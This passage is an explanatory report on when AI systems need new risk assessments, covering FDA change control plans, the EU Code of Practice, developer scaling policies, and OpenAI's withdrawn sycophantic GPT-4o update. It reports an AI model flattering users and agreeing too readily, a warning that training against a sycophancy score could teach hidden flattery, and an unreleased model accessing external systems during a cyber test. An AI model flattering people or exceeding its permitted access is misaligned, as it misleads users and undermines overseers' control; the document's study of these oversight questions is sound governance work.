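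The guidance covers part of this gap. Drift can be a trigger for retraining, and FDA expects manufacturers to monitor devices as they update them. It suggests they consider how they would detect worse results in a subgroup and whether they could return to an earlier version. However, these suggestions don't set limits that manufacturers have to meet. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises current guidance for not specifying how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes continuous measures, such as whether a model's predicted probabilities still match what happens to patients, with a regulator setting the acceptable range.

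That would make monitoring a proper trigger, but monitoring needs reliable information about outcomes. A hospital may not learn for months whether a patient the software cleared had cancer.

### Later steps by regulators

As of early December 2026, FDA does not appear to have replaced the August 2025 guidance, but it is considering how to regulate generative AI devices. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, announced in FDA (2026), to seek views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could retest modified devices on a standard set of tasks.

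That article mainly warns about language models that judge other AI systems. If a manufacturer uses a judge to choose between updates, the top-scoring update may only be the one that best fits that judge's scoring. FDA's discussion paper doesn't specify what evidence an update chosen this way needs. The article proposes a separate clinical evaluation under the plan's protocol, which seems sensible given how much the choice of grader changed the results in red teaming.

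The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper by November, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency also lists AI among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, finalised a document on them in August 2026. IMDRF (2026) describes the same three elements: specific changes, a protocol with criteria set in advance, and an assessment of the effects.

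### Whether other organisations can use the idea

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, calls the plan "the standout" of FDA's system because it sets the boundaries of acceptable change in advance. There is little evidence yet about how well the plan works in practice, but its design solves a problem with the triggers used elsewhere.

US agencies must reassess a high-impact use after a "significant modification", and Canada exempts retraining that doesn't significantly affect how a system works. In both cases someone has to decide what counts as significant, often after the work is finished, when a delay would be expensive. With a change control plan, organisations make much of that decision before they know which answer will be convenient. Colorado's repealed act would also have exempted some anticipated changes, but a company would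 only have had to document them, while FDA requires them to pass a test. The EU's AI Act likewise doesn't treat a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider planned for it in the original assessment.

An organisation that copies the idea should have someone with no stake in the product take FDA's place and approve the plan and any later change to it. If the team that wants the updates also writes and approves the criteria, it can set them so low that every update passes.

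The plan also covers only changes the manufacturer foresees. In the alarm example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the manufacturer hadn't planned for. FDA requires a new submission if the manufacturer wants to advertise that ability. Requiring a new submission is the safe default for unexpected changes, but it works only if somebody notices them.

Control over the model is a harder requirement to meet. The manufacturer of the skin lesion tool decides when to retrain it, can test the new version in private and can keep selling the old one if the test fails. The insurer may have none of these options if its claims chatbot runs on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can update on its own schedule.

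The insurer can still write a plan for what it controls. It might approve in advance adding new policy documents, provided the chatbot correctly answers a fixed set of questions about them. The plan would not cover letting the chatbot approve claims. For the supplier's updates, the insurer can set acceptance criteria for whatever version arrives, such as no successful attacks when it repeats its 300 red-team attempts. But the criteria are only useful if the insurer can act on a failure. It would need a contract that guarantees notice and access to the old version for long enough to run the tests. Without that, it can only reject an update by switching the chatbot off, so the plan should specify who can do that and how customers will get their answers in the meantime.

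## When the EU code of practice requires a new assessment of the most capable models

A change control plan suits a manufacturer that knows roughly what its next update will do, but developers of the most capable AI models often don't know what a new model can do until they have trained and tested it. For these developers, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines fixed dates with a list of events that should prompt a new assessment. Under the code, developers also choose some triggers of their own.

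Developers can use the Code to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Two of the Code's three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers risk assessment, including what triggers a new assessment.

### Whom the Code binds

The safety chapter binds only companies that sign it and that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm that arises specifically from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.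 The chapter does not cover the insurer, but it may cover the company that supplies the model for the insurer's chatbot.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks signatories have a strong incentive to follow the Code because regulators will assume that a company following it complies with the Act. That slightly overstates the benefit, since under the Code's terms, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

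### How a signatory identifies systemic risks

The developer starts by listing the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It uses general information, such as incident databases and forecasts, and what it knows about its own model and similar ones.

It then examines the nature and source of each risk. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Speed and irreversibility count as contributing features. The source may be a capability of the model (such as evading human oversight), a tendency (such as deceiving people) or its circumstances (such as access to tools or a very large number of users).

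Whatever the developer concludes, it must also assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Under the NIST framework, an organisation that overlooks a risk in the MAP function may never test for it. Signatories to the EU code, by contrast, must always consider the four specified risks. They have more discretion over discrimination, which the code gives only as an example to consider when they compile their list of risks.

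For each risk, the developer writes scenarios in which the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests can include red teaming and must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The developer then compares the results with its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer also adds a safety margin, because its tests may not have revealed everything the model can do.

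If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and identify the risks again. The developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as organisations do under NIST's framework, but it has to justify them in writing to a regulator.

### What it has to write down

The developer sets out its standing process in a document called the Framework. It describes the risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, who is responsible and the trigger points for extra tests. It also gives the developer's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Within five business days of the Framework's approval, the developer must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

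Each model also needs a Model Report, in which the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The report includes test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer normally sends it to the AI Office by the time of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must send an interim version without delay.

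For re-evaluation, the most useful part of the Model Report is its list of foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. Suppose a developer accepts a model's cyber risk because the model loses track of tasks that last more than a few hours. The developer would list "the model can work reliably for days" as a condition. If a new tool later makes that possible, an engineer who has never read the original assessment can see that the assessment needs reopening.

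The public sees much less, because the developer publishes summaries only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The insurer therefore can't count on seeing the full assessment of the model it uses.

### Which events and dates trigger a new assessment

| Trigger | What the developer has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger point the developer chose, such as an amount of time or training compute, a development stage, wider user access, more computing power per answer, or new tools | A lighter evaluation, such as an automated test | Set by the developer |
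| Release of a new model | Full assessment and Model Report | Before release |
| A deliberate change that undermines the case for release, such as further training or new tools | Full assessment and updated report | Before releasing the change |
| Other grounds, such as a listed condition coming true, a material change in use, a serious incident or near miss, or evidence that earlier tests were unreliable | Full assessment and updated report | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware |
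| Time since the last report, for a developer's most capable models on the market | Full assessment and updated report | At least every six months |
| Time since release, or evidence that the Framework is inadequate or that the developer isn't following it | Assessment of the Framework itself | Every 12 months, or sooner if such evidence appears |

The chapter doesn't specify how much training compute can increase between the lighter evaluations, so one developer could test at every doubling and another at every tenfold increase, provided each justified its choice. A full assessment doesn't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid.

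The six-month rule has three exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. Even if the model hasn't changed, the developer has to update the report if a new attack on it undermines the case for release.

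An incident can require a new assessment even if it involves a similar model from another company. So can a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A developer that follows the Code therefore has to track other companies' incidents and near misses as well as its own.

Serious incidents also have reporting deadlines, which run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

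| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report to the authorities, which is due within ten days if someone has died. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code sets no fixed deadline for the developer to decide whether the model's risks are still acceptable.

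### What makes each developer test again

The Code leaves developers to choose the triggers for lighter assessments, so these depend on each developer's own policy. Early policies used multiples of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with improvements in how efficiently a developer uses it. If computing power and efficiency each triple, effective compute increases ninefold.

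| Developer | Earlier trigger | More recent triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or six months | A report every three to six months; public release of a significantly more capable model; discovery that an internal model poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI | More than twofold effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | A new frontier model for release; an agent that substantially extends capabilities, even if only staff use it; a significant change in how people can use a model; an unexpectedly large gain from a small update |
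| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning | First external release of a new frontier model; a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

Anthropic's entry comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still the newest version on 2 December. Under the policy, Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report that covers several models at once. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these reports go further than system cards, the documents that accompany individual models, because they assess the overall level of risk. When Anthropic determines that an internal model is riskier, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, so a slow decision delays the deadline.

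OpenAI's triggers are from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's are from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets the EU Code and a Californian law.

All three companies have moved away from fixed multiples of compute, and only Anthropic has kept a calendar rule. They probably moved away from compute multiples because training compute has become a poorer guide to capability. Developers can now improve a model considerably without a larger training run, by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each answer. Anthropic says it made its policy less specific partly because it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It now relies more on written arguments that the risk is low.

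One advantage of the old multiples over dates was that they triggered assessments sooner when progress sped up. In an illustration from Anthropic's policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the trigger would come after 3.8 months, while a six-month rule would still take six months.

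Even a numerical trigger depended on someone checking it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticised the company for promising only to check "routinely" whether it had passed the six-month or fourfold limit. A reply, apparently from an Anthropic employee, insisted that this already meant a full assessment at least every six months, but the company's wording should have settled the question.

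OpenAI's experience with an unreleased model called Astra shows why tests during development matter. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest cyber risk level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra*, further evaluations had convinced OpenAI that Astra was at that level. If OpenAI had first tested for these capabilities just before release, it would have had much less time to prepare safeguards.

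After an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cyber test, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training and began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### How far capabilities move between reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that models' "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software. At this pace, the growth over t months is:

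growth = 2^(t/3.6)

In early 2025, METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months. The difference has a large effect on what a fixed review date allows:

| Time between reviews | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10.1 times |

Time horizons now grow about as much between reviews held every three months as they did between reviews held every six months at the older pace. The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026. If the trend continued, that would rise to about 86 hours after six months and 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after a year.

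An organisation can also use the formula to calculate how often to review, based on the growth it is willing to accept. It would need a review every 3.6 months to keep the time horizon from more than doubling between reviews, or about every two months to limit growth to 50%.

This doesn't mean that risk triples in six months. A model that can do longer software tasks isn't necessarily better at manipulating people or designing a weapon, and it may have stronger safeguards than its predecessor. Risk can also rise suddenly instead of in step with capability. Suppose a cyberattack takes an expert 80 hours. The time horizon would reach 80 hours after about 5.6 months, shortly before a six-monthly review. A developer that had judged its models unable to carry out the attack might be wrong by then, and perhaps earlier, since a model sometimes completes tasks longer than its time horizon.

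The trend also runs across successive models. A model released in May doesn't triple its time horizon by November unless its developer retrains it or gives it better tools. Each new model needs a full assessment before release in the EU, so the six-month rule is mainly a safeguard for models already on the market.

The larger gap is for models that a developer uses internally before release, or never releases. The Code requires lighter evaluations during development, at points the developer chooses, but does not require the first full assessment until release. Anthropic's 30-day rule narrows this gap for the company's internal models. On METR's trend, the time horizon grows by only about 21% in 30 days.

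### Who decides that a trigger has been met

Critics can fairly object that the developer usually decides for itself whether a new assessment is needed. Most of the Code's event triggers depend on whether a change is "material" or whether there are "reasonable grounds" to think an assessment has become unreliable. The company that makes this judgement also wants to sell the model, much as the US officials who classified tools also wanted to use them.

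A dispute over Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research shows how hard such a judgement can be. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Judging this second condition requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

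Anthropic assessed these risks in its August 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because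 the earlier one is about a single model, while the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic declared the threshold met before it believed that any released model had crossed it, so the case doesn't show a company refusing to admit that it has met a trigger. But the consequences are unclear. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. A decision about future models doesn't obviously mean that any present model has crossed it. Anthropic can also revise the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) records that it had done so since the previous report.

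The usual answer to the objection is to bring in outside evaluators. The Code requires independent evaluators to take part in a full assessment, unless the model is at least as safe as an earlier one or the developer searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and have enough access and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

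These evaluators join only after the developer has accepted that it needs a full assessment, so they can't easily correct a decision not to do one. Under a separate rule, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who finds a dangerous new capability can then supply evidence for a reassessment that the developer hadn't planned.

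METR's outside review was valuable because METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data and published its disagreement with the company. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't fully check who was right.

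Both companies are expanding this kind of access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced work with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), reports that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposes that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

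Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office's enforcement powers have included demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

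The AI Office had held those powers for only four months at the start of December 2026, and there is little public evidence yet of how it uses them. It may also lack the staff to challenge a developer's technical judgement. When the Code's chairs finished it, they recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. For now, the dated triggers are probably the easiest to enforce, as with New York's yearly audits, although the developer may still claim one of the exceptions.

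### The separate rules for high-risk systems

Most organisations will never train a model large enough for the Code to apply. They are more likely to be subject to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The tool that scores the insurer's job applicants would normally count as high-risk.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand. It must review the process regularly, but the article sets no fixed interval.

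A system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This means a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

The Act deals with drift through monitoring after sale, because drift isn't a modification. The provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data about the system's performance, and use what it learns in the Article 9 process. Organisations that use the system also have to monitor it and tell the provider about risks they find.

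A deployer can take on the provider's duties by changing a system. If the insurer adapted its general-purpose claims chatbot to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to complete a conformity assessment. An intake form that records only which software a department wants to use would not show this change in purpose.

The 2026 amendments postponed these rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply generally come under them only if their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to sell early and change little. Until the rules apply, the insurer has to rely on its contract with the vendor.

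## How a ChatGPT update passed OpenAI's tests and was withdrawn

A contract with a vendor matters most when the vendor changes its model, because even the vendor may not know what an update will do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It had done well in most of OpenAI's tests, but the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

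OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains in detail what went wrong. In *2nd May 2025*, the software developer Willison (2025) compared it to a good postmortem of a system outage. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and adds details that OpenAI left out.

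### What OpenAI changed and tested

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes involving memory and fresher data.

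Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from 29 April, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness, on prepared prompts | Generally good |
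| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test, in which some users get the new version | Ratings, preferences and use | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable metrics and released the update because users in the trial liked it. Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

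### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation) to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

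The previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't restore an older version because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had also received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

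An organisation that reassesses a model after an incident should assess both the version it is withdrawing and the version it is restoring. It should also treat odd messages from users as a possible reason to reassess, since they may arrive weeks before anyone would call the problem an incident.

### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it, so in NIST's terms it had mapped the risk but never measured it. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

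The numbers that outweighed the testers' warning were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI relied partly on users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a trial, so the result was weak evidence that the approval was deserved.

OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and its release notes gave too little information. Safety tests could block a launch, but OpenAI mostly used results on behaviour such as deception to track progress. Testing the changes separately couldn't show their combined effect. The FDA asks medical device manufacturers to assess the combined effect of changes to their devices.

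### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when other results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

There is good evidence that OpenAI built the sycophancy test. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. According to *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, when OpenAI later made GPT-5 "warmer", it announced the change and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

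However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on LessWrong, warns that this may eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing. The low sycophancy scores can't rule that out unless the test catches subtle flattery.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes how the company updated GPT-5 in October 2025 with help from more than 170 mental health experts and introduced tests for emotional reliance. But the safety results in the system cards for the new ChatGPT models of March, May and August 2026 include no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI may still run the sycophancy test internally, but outsiders can't use these cards to check whether the improvement lasted.

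It is also unclear whether a bad result now blocks a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the March model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm tests. OpenAI released it after trials with users showed no increase in undesirable self-harm responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that with the August model, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy in long simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released this model too, again relying on online trials that showed no increase, and said it would investigate why the results differed.

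This isn't a simple repeat of April 2025, because these trials looked for harmful responses and not just for satisfied users. The simulated conversations are also deliberately difficult, so the 9.9% doesn't describe ordinary use. But a trial has to be large to detect a rare harm. Suppose harmful replies occur in 1 of every 10,000 conversations (p₁) and an update doubles that to 2 (p₂). For an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed with each version is roughly:

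n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)² = 7.84 × 0.0003/0.0001² ≈ 235,000

OpenAI has enough users for a trial of that size, but it doesn't report the size alongside the result.

Outside evidence on sycophancy is mixed. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that chatbots would eventually repeat an obvious falsehood if users kept pushing. The university says that AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

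Commercial pressure may work against those changes. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o stayed available in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

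Court cases may eventually produce more evidence about OpenAI's testing. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. The eight suits allege that OpenAI rushed out models with insufficient safety testing and used sycophancy to build dependency (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, have brought a separate case. His conversations with ChatGPT about suicide began in March, before the April update, so restoring the March version couldn't have resolved the concerns their case raises.

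### When a supplier changes the model

The April update changed ChatGPT, but a business that uses a model through a supplier's programming interface (API) can have the same problem. The model's answers can change even when the business has not changed its own software.

**Version pinning** reduces this risk. The business requests a fixed version by its exact identifier, instead of a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer model. In May 2026 OpenAI offered its new ChatGPT default to developers under the name "chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT update rolls out GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations*. If the insurer built its claims chatbot on such a name, the chatbot could switch to a new model overnight.

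*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers. All nine offered versioned identifiers, but only five documented how to pin a version, and only two published a list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in 19 months.

A supplier can still change the filters or other software around a pinned model. None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests.

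Providers do not announce every change to their models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 API endpoints (each a particular model from a particular provider) over more than four months, and reports 37 suspected changes at 29 of them, or 15%. The checks looked for shifts in the probabilities that a model assigns to its next piece of text, which can reveal a change but not whether it matters to a customer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a cheap alternative that needs only the model's outputs. It repeats borderline inputs, on which even a tiny change to the model can alter the answer.

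Suppliers also retire pinned versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), so a business needs advance notice and a period in which both versions work. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could keep the old default for three months after the May 2026 update. Retirement dates can depend on who hosts the model. Anthropic itself stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September.

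The insurer's **contract** should therefore specify:

- how much notice it gets before a version changes or disappears
- how long the old version stays available
- which changes to filters, instructions and connected tools the supplier must report
- how soon the supplier must report an incident
- that the insurer may test the model and keep the results

The right to test is worth having in writing, because six of the nine providers have terms restricting benchmarking or competing uses that could discourage testing. A small customer may be unable to negotiate any of this, but it can still pin a version and run its own tests.

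**Regression tests** check whether things that used to work still do. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping these tests by risk, setting a pass mark for each group, and holding back any update that misses a mark. The researchers tried 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models. Code for logging in and querying databases was stable, but outputs for tasks with strict formats often changed. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another added data around its answers. A database function from one model passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced update, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so it could have been chance.

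Together these measures would put MANAGE 3.1 and 3.2 into practice. The contract and notices help the insurer monitor its supplier, and the regression tests help it monitor the supplier's model.

### How much one update can change

OpenAI's results for its ChatGPT models show that behaviour can change unevenly in three months. The table gives the share of replies that stayed within policy on difficult test conversations, measured without the additional safeguards OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

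| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May 2026 | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, 6 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |

The August model did worse than the June one on all four tests, and OpenAI found the first three declines statistically significant. But the August model made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult prompts, so a customer that looked only at accuracy would have welcomed the update.

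### Whether every update needs a full review

OpenAI concluded from the April episode that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". That conclusion and the table above both support a full review of every update. *AI Assurance* recommends treating a change of model as a separate release, because instructions a business has written for one model may work differently with the next.

Finding time to review every release fully is difficult. OpenAI released three more versions in the 67 working days after 5 May. If a full review took 20 working days, a customer that reviewed each version would have spent 60 of those 67 days on reviews. It would probably start reviewing less thoroughly, or stay on an old version and miss the improvements.

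A full review might not have caught the problem with the April update. OpenAI ran several kinds of check, but none measured sycophancy, and spending longer on them wouldn't have changed that. The better approach is to use a small, fast test to decide when a full review is necessary, provided the test can also detect unexpected problems.

*RADE* (2026) proposes testing each update on a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. It also suggests a simple measure of drift:

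D = share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

Suppose the claims chatbot can answer a customer, refuse, or pass the request to a clerk. If the outcome changes for 30 of 500 requests, D is 6%, and someone should read those 30. The insurer should also run the old version twice, because if its outcomes differ between runs for 4% of requests, most of the 6% may be chance. But D doesn't measure changes in the content of answers. If the new version began assuring every customer that their claim would succeed, D could still be zero, because the chatbot would still be answering.

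The insurer therefore also has to grade the answers. Suppose the old version passes 285 of 300 test questions and the new one passes 276. Their results differ on 15 questions, of which the new version fails 12 and passes 3. If the update had made no real difference, each of the 15 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time. A result this unlikely is a reasonable threshold for starting a full review, even though the overall score fell by only three percentage points.

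The response can also depend on the kind of change. Abraham and Bucknall propose a full re-evaluation when capabilities or refusals shift beyond a set limit, updated documentation when behaviour drifts, and a logged disclosure when the supplier changes a component such as a filter. They acknowledge that suppliers could learn to do well on a known set of tests while their models drift in ways those tests don't cover, which is another reason to include new requests in the tests.

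The fast test also needs a person who tries the new version and can demand a full review without proving that something is wrong. OpenAI had testers try the new version in April 2025, but it didn't have to delay the release when they were uneasy about it.

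## A worked example of one lender's procedure

An organisation can combine intake, testing and re-evaluation in one procedure by building on ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable AI management standard from 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

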